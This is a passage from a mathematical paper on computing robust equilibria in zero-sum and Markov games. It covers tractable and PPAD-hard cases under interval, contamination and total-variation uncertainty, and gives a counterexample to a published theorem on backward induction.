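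$$\alpha\,\lVert x\rVert_{p^*}\,\lVert y\rVert_\infty ,$$

which contains the opponent's largest probability. The ball that works is $\lVert E\rVert_{1\to p^*}\le\alpha$, which is the column-wise ball from above. Player 2 needs the same condition on the transposed table.

The error can change player 1's best response. With $p=\infty$, the printed set limits the sum of absolute errors in each row to $\alpha$, and the penalty is $\alpha\max_\ell y_\ell$. Player 1 cannot influence this penalty, so it should respond exactly as in the nominal game, but under the theorem as printed it would randomise more evenly. With $p=1$, the printed set produces the product of maxima.

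### A worked example

Let player 2 pay player 1 according to

$$r^\star=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the nominal equilibrium, both players use their first action with probability 0.4, and the value of the game is 0.2. Suppose each player now guards against errors in its own rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 0.25 for each action of the opponent. If player 1 plays row 1 with probability $p$ and player 2 plays column 1 with probability $q$, their penalties are $0.25\max(p,1-p)$ and $0.25\max(q,1-q)$, respectively.

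Row 1's nominal payoff exceeds row 2's by $5q-2$. While $p$ is below 1/2, moving probability to row 1 also lowers player 1's penalty at a rate of 0.25. Player 1 is therefore willing to mix only if $5q-2+0.25=0$, so $q=0.35$. Player 2 loses $5p-2$ more in column 1 than in column 2. This must equal the rate of 0.25 at which moving probability to column 1 lowers player 2's penalty, so $p=0.45$.

At these policies, the nominal payment is 0.1875 and the penalties are 0.1375 for player 1 and 0.1625 for player 2. Their robust payoffs are therefore 0.05 and −0.35. The saddle value is $L=0.1875-0.1375+0.1625=0.2125$, which matches the value from the linear programme above.

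At a radius of exactly 0.5, the lack of strong convexity allows many equilibria, in which player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 uses any $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5. They all have the same value of $L$ and give player 2 a robust payoff of −0.5, but player 1's robust payoff rises from −0.1 to 0 as $q$ rises. This difference matters in games with several stages, where earlier stage games depend on the robust payoffs of later ones. Above 0.5, the only equilibrium is a fair coin toss by both players.

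### Intervals whose widths add up

Interval uncertainty is PPAD-hard in general, and the reduction works by choosing the radii $\rho_{k\ell}$ freely. Suppose instead that each radius is a part that depends on the row plus a part that depends on the column, $\rho_{k\ell}=a_k+b_\ell$. The penalty is then $\sum_ka_kx_k+\sum_\ell b_\ell y_\ell$, which splits. Player 1 ignores the column part and player 2 ignores the row part, so the robust equilibria are those of the zero-sum game with entries

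$$r^\star_{k\ell}-a_k+b_\ell .$$

One linear programme solves a one-stage game in which the uncertainty splits between the players, because some zero-sum game has the same equilibria. Kannan and Theobald, in *Games of fixed rank*, observe that the same is true of any two-player game in which the two payoffs in each cell sum to a term that depends only on the row plus a term that depends only on the column.

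For example, two firms might each choose between an established product and an experimental one. The radii are additive if an experimental product adds a fixed amount of uncertainty whatever the rival sells, but not if two experimental products interact unpredictably.

Splitting is sufficient but not necessary. Player 1's penalty depends only on how much the payments may be too high, and player 2's only on how much they may be too low. It is enough for the sum of these two tables of widths to be additive. Suppose player 1 distrusts only the diagonal cells of a square table, and player 2 distrusts only the others, both by the same width. Neither player's penalty splits, but the worst-case payoffs sum to a constant, so an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time.

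A change of scale also leaves a player's best responses alone. Heyman (2019), in *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games*, states the general rule: one can multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number, and add to them any amount that depends only on the opponent's action, without changing the equilibria. A game that such changes turn into a zero-sum game is strategically zero-sum, a class that Moulin and Vial introduced in 1978. The rule covers radii of the form

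$$\rho_{k\ell}=c\,r^\star_{k\ell}+a_k+b_\ell,\qquad -1<c<1 .$$

Suppose all the payments are positive and each may be wrong by up to 10%. Player 1 plans with $0.9\,r^\star$ and player 2 with $-1.1\,r^\star$, so the nominal equilibria are also the robust ones, however much the radii vary. If the payments have mixed signs, the radii are 10% of the absolute values and the argument fails. Heyman reports that Kontogiannis and Spirakis have an algorithm that tests whether an $m\times n$ game is strategically zero-sum in time of order $m^2n$.

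When the radii are only roughly additive, we can still compute an approximate equilibrium. If $\rho$ is an additive table plus a remainder $\delta$, we solve the game with the additive part alone. By the same reasoning as for the nominal equilibrium, neither player can gain more than $\max_{k,\ell}\delta_{k\ell}-\min_{k,\ell}\delta_{k\ell}$ by deviating from that solution in the original game.

### Grading the remainder by rank

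Kannan and Theobald define the rank of a two-player game as the rank of the sum of its payoff tables, so zero-sum games have rank 0. A matrix has rank at most $k$ if it is a sum of $k$ tables with entries of the form $u_iv_j$, where $u_i$ depends only on the row and $v_j$ only on the column. In the interval game, the payoff tables sum to $-2\rho$, so the game has the same rank as the radius matrix $\rho$.

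The rank of $\rho$ can overstate how hard the game is. If all the radii are equal, $\rho$ has rank 1, although the game is as easy to solve as the nominal one. It is better to remove the additive part first, by subtracting the row means and column means from $\rho$ and adding back the overall mean. No other additive table leaves a remainder of lower rank, because centring any such remainder in the same way gives the same result, and centring never raises the rank. Rescaling one player's payoffs may lower the rank further. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) gives an algorithm that decides whether a game is equivalent to one of lower rank and, if so, finds that game.

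Rank 1 already allows much richer behaviour than rank 0. Kannan and Theobald construct rank-1 games with $d$ actions per player and $2d-1$ separate equilibria. After a shift of player 2's payoffs, their game with $d=3$ becomes a zero-sum game with these ranges of payments:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 11 | 14 |
| Row 2 | 1 to 17 | 8 to 16 | 17 |
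| Row 3 | −2 to 22 | 7 to 19 | 18 |

The radius in row $k$ and column $\ell$ is $2k(3-\ell)$. In the nominal game, row 3 is always best for player 1 and column 1 for player 2, so the only equilibrium is row 3, column 1. The robust game has five equilibria: the three cells on the diagonal, an even mixture over the first two rows and columns, and an even mixture over the last two.

A polynomial-time algorithm nevertheless finds an exact equilibrium of any rank-1 game. Adsul and colleagues gave the first one in *Rank-1 Bi-matrix Games* (2010), and *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) describes a version that needs only linear programmes and a binary search. Let the payoff tables $A$ and $B$ satisfy $A_{k\ell}+B_{k\ell}=c_kd_\ell$. Player 2's payoff is then

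$$-x^\top Ay+\Big(\sum_kc_kx_k\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell d_\ell y_\ell\Big).$$

We replace the first bracket, $\sum_kc_kx_k$, with a guess $\lambda$. The remaining term besides $-x^\top Ay$ then depends only on player 2's policy, so the game becomes a zero-sum game with entries $A_{k\ell}-\lambda d_\ell$. We solve this game and compare $\sum_kc_kx_k$ at the solution with $\lambda$. If they are equal, the solution is an equilibrium of the original game. If the sum is larger, we raise $\lambda$, and if it is smaller, we lower it. The sum always lies between the smallest and largest $c_k$, so it must equal $\lambda$ for some $\lambda$ in that range.

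In the example we can take $c_k=k$, and $\lambda$ is a guess at player 1's average row number. The search starts at $\lambda=2$. The zero-sum game for that guess is solved by row 2 and column 2, so the average row number matches the guess and the search ends immediately.

The same method works for the L1 ball on the whole table. Let player 1 choose a number $s$ at least as large as each of its probabilities, and let player 2 choose $t$ in the same way. The penalty $\alpha\max_kx_k\max_\ell y_\ell$ becomes $\alpha st$, and the payoffs sum to $-2\alpha st$, which has rank 1. Garg and colleagues extended the rank-1 algorithm to games over polytopes, so this robust game has a polynomial-time algorithm even though its uncertainty doesn't split. In the worked example, a radius of 0.25 for the whole table moves the first-action probabilities to about 0.429 and 0.368, a smaller shift than with column-wise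 balls. Hardness therefore requires a product of the two policies, but a game with such a product isn't always hard.

With rank 2, the search needs two guesses at once, and *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* contains an example in which binary search fails. For every fixed rank $k$, Kannan and Theobald find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the input size and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the players' combined gain from deviating as a fraction of the largest entry of the payoff sum. Once the averages of the $k$ row factors are approximately known, the products of the two policies become linear, so the algorithm searches a grid of possible averages that covers every case. The running time grows exponentially with $k$. Removing the additive part first makes the error proportional to the part of the uncertainty that does not split, which may be far smaller than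 the payoffs.

Finding an exact equilibrium, however, is PPAD-hard from rank 3 upwards, as Mehta (2014) proved in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard*. The proof encodes a fixed-point problem in $k$ dimensions as a game of rank $k+1$. Binary search solves the one-dimensional problem, but the two-dimensional one is PPAD-hard. Mehta notes that this was the first problem with such an approximation scheme shown to be PPAD-hard. The hardness arises only at extreme precision, so games with a fixed-rank radius matrix are tractable for errors of ordinary size.

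Under interval uncertainty, finding an exact robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in zero-sum games where only three of player 1's actions have uncertain payments. This follows from Mehta's construction, in which the two payoffs sum to zero except in three rows. Subtracting a constant from player 2's payoffs in each of those rows makes the sums non-positive without changing any best response, so the reduction from two-player games to interval games applies. If only one action has uncertain payments, the radius matrix has rank 1 and the binary search works.

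Two uncertain actions give rank 2, a case Mehta left open. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) still treats rank 1 as the highest rank known to be tractable. It gives an algorithm for games whose payoffs are randomly 0 or 1, which runs in expected polynomial time for nearly all probabilities of a 1. Through the same reduction, the algorithm also solves interval games whose cells arise at random in this way, although their radius matrices usually have high rank.

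## Games with several stages: when the split survives and when it fails

When the uncertainty splits between the players, a one-stage game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum regularised game, and a convex programme finds one. McMahan and colleagues extend this result to Markov games. Their Theorem 4.3 covers two-player zero-sum games in which only the rewards are uncertain. They conclude that backward induction finds a robust Markov-perfect equilibrium in polynomial time if the uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular and player-decomposable at every state and step. A game with two steps and two actions per player is enough to show a gap in the proof.

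### What backward induction passes back

Let $V_1(s')$ and $V_2(s')$ be the players' robust payoffs from state $s'$ at the next step. In the current stage game, player 1 adds its expected later payoff to the nominal reward, and player 2 does the same with its own. Before any penalties at the current step, their tables have the entries

$$r^\star_{k\ell}+\sum_{s'}P^\star(s'\mid s,k,\ell)\,V_1(s')\qquad\text{and}\qquad -r^\star_{k\ell}+\sum_{s'}P^\star(s'\mid s,k,\ell)\,V_2(s').$$

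At this point the proof treats the game from the next step onwards as zero-sum, which would mean $V_2=-V_1$. That is not so. If $s'$ belongs to the last step and the players use the policies $x$ and $y$ there, the nominal payments cancel but the penalties do not:

$$V_1(s')+V_2(s')=-\big[\Omega_1(x)+\Gamma_1(y)+\Omega_2(y)+\Gamma_2(x)\big].$$

This sum is never positive when both uncertainty sets contain the nominal rewards, and it usually differs from state to state. The last stage game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, but the payoffs that backward induction passes back from it are not zero-sum.

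Within one stage, player 1 can ignore $\Gamma_1(y)$ because its actions don't change $y$. One stage earlier, however, its action affects the next state and therefore the penalty it will incur there. The same is true of player 2. If both players' penalties are large in the same states, both want to avoid those states, which gives them a common interest in the first stage that the nominal game lacks.

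Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, use a single shared worst case to keep the game zero-sum. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* treats games with exactly opposed rewards as general-sum. Neither paper discusses uncertainty that splits, where one might hope the difficulty disappears.

### A counterexample with two steps

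The last step has two states. In the calm state every payment is 0 and both players know it. In the uncertain state every payment is nominally 0 but may be anything between −2 and 2. The first step has no uncertainty, and its payments and transitions are as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | player 2 pays 0.5; uncertain state with probability 1/4 | no payment; uncertain state for certain |
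| Row 2 | no payment; uncertain state for certain | player 1 pays 0.5; uncertain state with probability 1/4 |

Every stage splits, because the first stage and the calm state have no penalties, and in the uncertain state each player's penalty is 2 whatever the policies are. So the calm state is worth 0 to both players and the uncertain state is worth −2.

Adding these values gives the first stage game. In the top-left cell, player 1 expects $0.5-\tfrac14\cdot2=0$ and player 2 expects $-0.5-\tfrac14\cdot 2=-1$. In the top-right and bottom-left cells, both expect −2. In the bottom-right cell, player 1 expects −1 and player 2 expects 0. These are the battle of the sexes payoffs minus 2, which arose earlier from interval uncertainty in a single stage.

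An algorithm that assumes the players' future values sum to zero fails here in one of two ways. If it keeps player 1's values and gives player 2 their negatives, it solves a zero-sum game with rows $(0,-2)$ and $(-2,-1)$, in which each player uses its first action with probability 1/3. Player 2 then expects −1 but could get −2/3 by always playing column 2. If it instead passes back the saddle values of the zero-sum regularised games, which are 0 in both states, it uses only the nominal payments and chooses row 1 and column 2, where each player expects −2 but could get −1 by switching actions alone.

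The construction works for any two-player game. Shift the payoff tables $A$ and $B$ so that their entries lie between $-M$ and 0, and let the payments in the uncertain state be wrong by up to $M$. Set

$$r^\star_{k\ell}=\frac{A_{k\ell}-B_{k\ell}}{2},\qquad \text{probability of the uncertain state}=-\frac{A_{k\ell}+B_{k\ell}}{2M}.$$

The probability lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting $M$ times this probability from $r^\star$ gives player 1's table, $A$, and subtracting the same amount from $-r^\star$ gives player 2's table, $B$. A polynomial-time algorithm for the games in Theorem 4.3 would therefore solve every two-player game, which makes the problem PPAD-hard. The transitions are known, and the uncertainty set is an L∞ ball, which McMahan and colleagues give as an example of a tractable set.

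Their definition requires strongly convex penalties, which a constant penalty is not, but a small change to the example meets the condition. Player 1 gets a separate 2-norm ball of errors for each column, and player 2 gets one for each row. As in the one-stage case, a radius of $\alpha$ then gives player 1 a penalty of $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_2$ and player 2 a penalty of $\alpha\lVert y\rVert_2$. The radius is a tiny $\eta$ at the first stage and in the calm state, and $2\sqrt2+\eta$ in the uncertain state.

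In both last-step states the nominal payments are 0, so each player minimises its penalty by tossing a fair coin, which gives its policy a norm of $1/\sqrt2$. The calm state is then worth $-\eta/\sqrt2$ to each player and the uncertain one $-2-\eta/\sqrt2$. These values still differ by exactly 2, so the first stage is battle of the sexes again, apart from a constant and the first-stage penalties. Each player's first-stage penalty varies by at most $(1-1/\sqrt2)\,\eta\approx0.29\,\eta$ across its policies. An equilibrium of the new game is therefore an approximate equilibrium of battle of the sexes, with an error of at most that amount.

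With $n$ actions per player, the larger radius becomes $M\sqrt n+\eta$ and the error stays below $\eta$. Finding an equilibrium with error $1/n$ is PPAD-hard when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so $\eta=M/n$ is small enough for the hardness to carry over. Strong convexity makes each stage easier to solve but does not remove the difficulty caused by the sums that pass between stages.

The theorem has not been corrected in the published record. McMahan and colleagues posted their preprint on 13 June 2024, and its listing shows no later version. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, and its proceedings page shows no erratum.

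### When the later payoffs do no harm

Much of the theorem can be saved. Write $S(s')=V_1(s')+V_2(s')$ for the sum of the later payoffs, and

$$T_{k\ell}=\sum_{s'}P^\star(s'\mid s,k,\ell)\,S(s')$$

for its expected value after row $k$ and column $\ell$. Suppose that $T_{k\ell}=a_k+b_\ell$ at every state and step. Player 2's expected later payoff is then $a_k+b_\ell$ minus player 1's. Player 2 cannot change $a_k$, which depends only on the row, so it can leave that term out when it compares its own policies. Both players' best responses come from the function

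$$L(x,y)=\sum_{k,\ell}x_ky_\ell\Big[r^\star_{k\ell}+\sum_{s'}P^\star(s'\mid s,k,\ell)V_1(s')-b_\ell\Big]-\Omega_1(x)+\Omega_2(y),$$

which player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises. It is concave in $x$ and convex in $y$, as in the one-stage case, so a convex programme solves the stage. The algorithm then computes both players' actual robust payoffs at the solution, with $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ included, and passes both back. It cannot store one number per state and flip its sign.

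In the counterexample the sum is 0 in the calm state and −4 in the uncertain state, so $T$ has rows $(-1,-4)$ and $(-4,-1)$. The probability of reaching the uncertain state depends on whether the players' choices match, so $T$ cannot be written as a row term plus a column term.

There are several natural games in which $T$ is always additive, whatever the later sums are.

- **One player controls the transitions.** If the next state depends only on player 1's action, $T$ depends only on the row. The stage game then needs only player 1's later values. If player 2 is in control, the entries are $r^\star_{k\ell}$ minus player 2's expected later payoff. The controller may differ from state to state.
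- **The transitions are additive.** Suppose that a coin decides whose action determines the next state, so that the transition probabilities are a row term plus a column term. The stage game combines the row term with player 1's later values and the column term with player 2's.
- **One player moves in each state,** as in chess. The stage game is then one player's own convex problem. Backward induction works here even if the game is not zero-sum and the uncertainty does not split, because there is no second policy to multiply with the first.

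The remaining easy case depends on the penalties instead of the transitions. If $S(s')$ is the same at every state, $T$ is a constant. This happens, for example, when every reward at a given step may be wrong by the same amount in every state. Each player then loses a fixed amount at each step, whichever states are reached, so the robust equilibria are the same as the nominal ones.

Equal radii are not enough for other sets. A 2-norm ball of radius $\alpha$ lowers a player's payoff by $\alpha$ in a state where the player chooses one action for certain, but by only $\alpha/\sqrt n$ where the player mixes evenly over $n$ actions. The sum can vary even within a single state. In the previous section's example with radius 0.5, it depends on which equilibrium the algorithm finds.

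If $T$ is only roughly additive, say an additive table plus a remainder $\delta$, one can take $\delta/2$ out of each player's table and solve what is left. Neither player can then gain more than

$$\tfrac12\big(\max_{k,\ell}\delta_{k\ell}-\min_{k,\ell}\delta_{k\ell}\big)$$

by deviating in that stage, and the gains from different steps add up at worst. When the remainder is a product $c_kd_\ell$, the binary search for rank-1 games finds an equilibrium of the stage, provided the penalties are piecewise linear. A machine that breaks down only if both players overload it, each independently with some probability, would be such a case.

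### Contamination: nature sometimes picks the next state

So far the transitions have been known. Uncertain transitions generally give the two players different later tables even when the later game is zero-sum, but some common uncertainty sets do so harmlessly. The simplest is contamination, in which the next state comes from the nominal distribution with probability $1-\beta$ and from any distribution nature likes with probability $\beta$. Player $i$'s worst expected later payoff after a joint action $a$ is

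$$(1-\beta)\sum_{s'}P^\star(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')+\beta\min_{s'}V_i(s').$$

The second term is the same for every joint action, so it cannot affect a choice at this step. It is also the same for every current state, so it cannot affect a choice at any earlier step. By backward induction, each player's robust payoff equals its payoff in a nominal game whose later values are multiplied by $1-\beta$ at each step, plus an amount that does not depend on the state. That amount depends on the later policies, but those are already fixed when the players choose at the current step. So the two games have the same Markov-perfect equilibria.

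This argument holds for any number of players and any relation between their rewards. Contamination turns the robust game into a nominal one with the same tables, which is exactly as hard to solve as any other nominal game of its kind. If the rewards are zero-sum, one linear programme per state and step is enough.

In the two-step game from the first section, state $x$ is worth 2 to player 1 and state $y$ is worth 0, and play nominally reaches $x$ only after (Up, Left). With $\beta=0.2$, player 1's table has rows $(2.6,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$. Player 2's losses are 0.4 higher than these entries in every cell, because nature may send play to $x$ after any joint action. The robust payoffs therefore sum to −0.4 in every cell, so the equilibria are those of the zero-sum game with player 1's table. Player 1 plays Up with probability $5/18$. When only the top-left cell was uncertain, the sum in that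 cell differed from the sum in the others.

The value of $\beta$ may change from step to step, but not from one joint action to another. If it is $\beta_{k\ell}$ and the later game is zero-sum, the two worst-case tables sum to

$$-\beta_{k\ell}\big(\max_{s'}V_1(s')-\min_{s'}V_1(s')\big),$$

and a suitable choice of the $\beta_{k\ell}$ can reproduce any pattern, which makes the stage PPAD-hard. If $\beta$ varies only between states, each stage at that step is still easy, but the varying sums cause the same trouble one step earlier. Uniform contamination with $\beta=1$ multiplies all later values by 0. The flawed hardness construction for transitions in McMahan and colleagues is of this kind.

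Uniform contamination explains a result that might otherwise seem to contradict PPAD-hardness. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses this set for games with any number of players, each guarding against its own worst case. For two players with opposed rewards, its algorithm reaches an $\epsilon$-approximate robust Nash equilibrium. It has access to a simulator that draws a next state for any chosen state and joint action, and up to logarithmic factors it needs

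$$\frac{H^3\,|\mathcal S|\,(|\mathcal A_1|+|\mathcal A_2|)}{\epsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{H,\frac1\beta\Big\}$$

draws. More uncertainty lowers the cost of learning. The reduction suggests why: if later values shrink by a factor of $1-\beta$ at each step, rewards of at most 1 can add up to no more than $1/\beta$, however long the game is.

Contamination is convenient, but it provides a rather weak kind of robustness. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) contains the single-agent version of the reduction, in which a contaminated problem with discount factor $\gamma$ has the same optimal policy as an ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$. The paper uses this to illustrate the limited usefulness of contamination sets. A player guarding against contamination behaves like one who expects the game to end early. It does not avoid the actions whose outcomes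 are hardest to predict, because all actions are equally unpredictable in the model.

### Total-variation balls

With a total-variation ball of radius $\beta$, as an earlier section showed, the worst case for a player moves a probability of $\beta$ from the player's best next states to its worst. Suppose that every state has a nominal probability of at least $\beta$ after every joint action. Nature can then always take the whole amount from the best state, and the player's worst expected later payoff is

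$$\sum_{s'}P^\star(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-\beta\big(\max_{s'}V_i(s')-\min_{s'}V_i(s')\big).$$

For example, suppose three next states in a zero-sum game are worth 0, 1 and 5 to player 1, and let $\beta=0.2$. If their nominal probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, player 1 expects 2.3 in the nominal model and 1.3 in its worst case, while player 2 expects to lose 3.3 in its own worst case. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these values become 1.3, 0.3 and 2.3. With both sets of probabilities, each player's worst case is 1 worse than the nominal model.

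The loss is the same for every joint action and every current state, so it does not affect decisions at this step or any earlier one. If the condition holds at every step, the robust equilibria are exactly the nominal ones, again for any number of players. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs then sum to a number that depends only on the step, and linear programmes solve the game.

The condition is demanding because the probabilities of $|\mathcal S|$ states sum to 1, so $\beta$ can be at most $1/|\mathcal S|$, which is 0.02 with 50 states. It is enough that, after every joint action, the states that player $i$ values most together have a nominal probability of at least $\beta$, but checking this somewhat weaker condition requires knowing the later values. Where the condition holds, guarding against the errors changes nobody's behaviour, so the players could ignore the uncertainty and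 play the nominal equilibrium.

Without the condition, computing an equilibrium with total-variation balls is PPAD-hard even if every joint action has the same radius. Let $\beta=0.2$, and suppose the last step has two states, $g$ and $b$. Player 2 pays 10 in $g$ and receives 10 in $b$. At the first step, player 2 pays player 1 the amounts in the battle-of-the-sexes table $A$, with rows $(0,-2)$ and $(-2,-1)$. The nominal probability of reaching $g$ is 0.05 when the row and column match and 0.2 when they differ.

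In player 1's worst case, the game never reaches $g$, whatever the players do, so player 1's table is $A-10$. In player 2's worst case, the probability of $g$ rises to 0.25 in the matching cells and 0.4 in the others, which gives player 2 later payoffs of 5 and 2. Subtracting the first payments gives rows $(5,4)$ and $(4,6)$. This is battle of the sexes with 6 added to the shifted payoffs. The game has become hard because nature cannot take a probability of 0.2 from a state that has only 0.05, so the loss depends on the joint action. For general tables, the nominal probability of $g$ is $-(A_{k\ell}+B_{k\ell})/(2M)$, where the last payments $M$ are large enough to keep this probability below $\beta$.

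Total-variation balls also make learning harder, because nature may move probability to a state that the nominal game never reaches and the learner has no data about. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a lower bound on online learning in general-sum robust games, and avoids the problem by assuming that every player's lowest possible value is 0. One can meet this assumption by adding an absorbing fail state with reward 0, which leaves optimal play in the nominal game unchanged and keeps the worst case within what the learner can observe. Adding this state does not make equilibria easier to compute. If we add a fail state to the example above and raise the other payoffs so that none is negative, nature sends the lost probability there instead, and the first-stage tables change only by constants.

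Kullback–Leibler balls have no comparable rule based on a minimum probability. For a small radius $\beta$, the loss is about $\sqrt{2\beta}$ times the standard deviation of the player's later value, and this standard deviation generally depends on the joint action. The players then share an interest in joint actions with predictable outcomes.

### Who pays for the regulariser

The distinction between equal best responses and equal payoffs also matters for regularised games without uncertainty. Suppose each player in a zero-sum Markov game receives an entropy bonus at every step, equal to $\tau$ times the entropy of its own policy. In the own-charged version, each player keeps its own bonus. In the zero-sum regularised version, the opponent's bonus is also subtracted from each player's payoff, so that the payoffs cancel. In a single stage, both versions give the same best responses, because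 a player cannot change the opponent's bonus. Over several stages, a player can change it by steering play towards states where the opponent will randomise more or less.

A game in which all rewards are 0 shows the difference. It lasts four steps, and at the first step each player chooses between two actions. If the choices match, the players spend the remaining three steps in a state where each again has two actions. There, both choose uniformly at random at each step, and each earns a total bonus of $3\tau\log2$. If the choices differ, they spend those three steps in a state where each has only one action, and they earn nothing.

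In the own-charged version, both players therefore want to match. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which they choose their first action at the first step. Player 1 gains $3\tau\log 2\,(2q-1)$ per unit of probability that it moves to that action, and it loses entropy at the rate $\tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A best response balances the two:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=3\log 2\,(2q-1).$$

Player 2's condition is the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Both conditions hold when each player tosses a fair coin. They also hold at $p=q=2/3$, where both sides equal $\log 2$, and by symmetry at $p=q=1/3$. The game therefore has three equilibria for every value of $\tau$, even though it has no rewards. In the zero-sum regularised version, the later bonuses cancel, so every later state is worth 0 and the fair coin toss is the only equilibrium.

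As an earlier section noted, an entropy bonus does not make a zero-sum matrix game PPAD-hard, but it does make the own-charged version of a longer game PPAD-hard, even with the same $\tau$ in every state. Suppose the first stage leads either to a free state, where all payments are 0 and each player has $n$ actions, or to a forced state, where steep fines make one action almost certain for each player. Play then stays in that state for the remaining $H-1$ steps.

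Each player earns $(H-1)\tau\log n$ more in the free state than in the forced one. We can make the first stage reproduce any two payoff tables with entries in a range of that size by choosing the first payments and transition probabilities as in the counterexample. The entropy bonus at the first stage changes a player's payoff by at most $\tau\log n$, or $1/(H-1)$ of the range. If the horizon is polynomial in $n$, an equilibrium of this game gives an approximate equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, close enough for the problem to be PPAD-hard.

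An entropy bonus and a Kullback–Leibler penalty relative to the uniform policy differ by the constant $\tau\log n$, where $n$ is the player's number of actions. This constant does not affect the equilibria of a single-stage game, but it can change them in a game with several stages, only if $n$ varies between states. It varies in the four-step example, where using the divergence makes both later states worth 0, so the extra equilibria disappear. The hardness construction still works with the divergence because it relies on fines and has $n$ actions in every state.

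Of the two versions, only the own-charged one is the robust game that corresponds to errors in the rewards, since each player there bears its own worst case and no one else's. The zero-sum version has a single value at each state, and backward induction solves it with one convex programme per stage. Its solution can still serve as an approximation to the own-charged game. Player 1's payoff in the own-charged version equals its payoff in the zero-sum version plus the total bonus that player 2 collects. A deviation by player 1 cannot raise the first part, and it cannot change player 2's bonus at the first step. So it gains at most

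$$(H-1)\,\tau\log|\mathcal A_2| ,$$

and player 2 can gain at most $(H-1)\,\tau\log|\mathcal A_1|$. For a robust game whose uncertainty splits, the same argument replaces $\tau\log|\mathcal A_2|$ with the range of $\Omega_2+\Gamma_1$ over all states, steps and policies of player 2. The approximation is good when the penalties are small compared with the payoffs divided by the horizon, and it costs no more than solving the zero-sum version.

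## Algorithms for regularised zero-sum Markov games

In the zero-sum version of a regularised game, each player's entropy bonus is also subtracted from the opponent's payoff. Backward induction solves this version with one convex programme per state and step. Some robust games reduce to this problem under the conditions described earlier.

Solving a convex programme requires the whole payoff table in one place. In an iterative method, each player repeatedly updates its policy by a short formula, using only the expected payoff of each of its own actions against the opponent's current policy. Such methods suit large tables, and they also describe how learning agents might reach an equilibrium by themselves.

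### The softmax equations

Let $A$ hold the payments from player 2 to player 1 in one matrix game, and let $H(x)$ be the entropy of a policy $x$. The regularised game is

$$\max_x\min_y\; f_\tau(x,y)=x^\top Ay+\tau H(x)-\tau H(y).$$

Against a fixed $y$, player 1 maximises its expected payoff plus its bonus. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one action to another gains nothing, which gives the first formula below. The second follows in the same way for player 2:

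$$x_k\propto\exp\big((Ay)_k/\tau\big),\qquad y_\ell\propto\exp\big(-(x^\top A)_\ell/\tau\big).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the weights are divided by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1. These softmax policies give better actions more weight and every action a positive probability. The equilibrium is the only pair of policies that satisfies both formulas. Game theorists call it a quantal response equilibrium, a name McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who observe their payoffs with random noise.

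The same equations cover a Kullback–Leibler penalty relative to any reference policies $\mu$ and $\nu$. The penalty equals an entropy bonus plus terms linear in the policies, so one can add $\tau\log\mu_k$ to row $k$ of the table, subtract $\tau\log\nu_\ell$ from column $\ell$, and solve the resulting entropy-regularised game.

Take the first step of the two-step game from the first section, with rows $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The bonuses don't change this table. At the second step both players still toss fair coins, their bonuses cancel, and the two later states are still worth 2 and 0. If player 1 plays Up with probability $p$ and player 2 plays Left with probability $q$, the softmax equations become

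$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{4q-1}{\tau},\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1-4p}{\tau}.$$

At $\tau=1$ the solution is $p\approx0.511$ and $q\approx0.261$. At $\tau=0.1$ it is $p\approx0.281$ and $q\approx0.226$. As $\tau$ tends to 0, both probabilities approach the original equilibrium value of 1/4.

### Why simultaneous updates can cycle

The multiplicative weights method is the standard way to learn in a matrix game. Each player multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta\times\text{payoff})$, where $\eta$ is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Without a bonus, each iteration in the example adds $\eta(4q-1)$ to player 1's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and subtracts $\eta(4p-1)$ from player 2's.

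Measure the distance to the equilibrium by $D$, the sum of the two players' KL divergences from their equilibrium policies to their current ones. For very small steps, $D$ changes at the rate

$$\big(p-\tfrac14\big)(4q-1)-\big(q-\tfrac14\big)(4p-1)=0 .$$

The two terms cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the policies cycle around a closed loop forever. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version, in which almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The regulariser in the title is part of the learning rule, and the payoffs contain no bonus.

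Every step of finite size increases $D$, because $D$ is a convex function of the log-odds and its first-order change is zero. The policies therefore spiral outwards, although their averages over time still converge.

An entropy bonus in the payoffs changes the update to

$$x_k\;\leftarrow\;\propto\; x_k^{\,1-\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta(Ay)_k\big).$$

The exponent $1-\eta\tau$ pulls the policy towards the uniform one. Near the equilibrium of the example, an iteration multiplies the distance, in suitably scaled coordinates, by

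$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2+c^2\eta^2},\qquad c=4\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)} .$$

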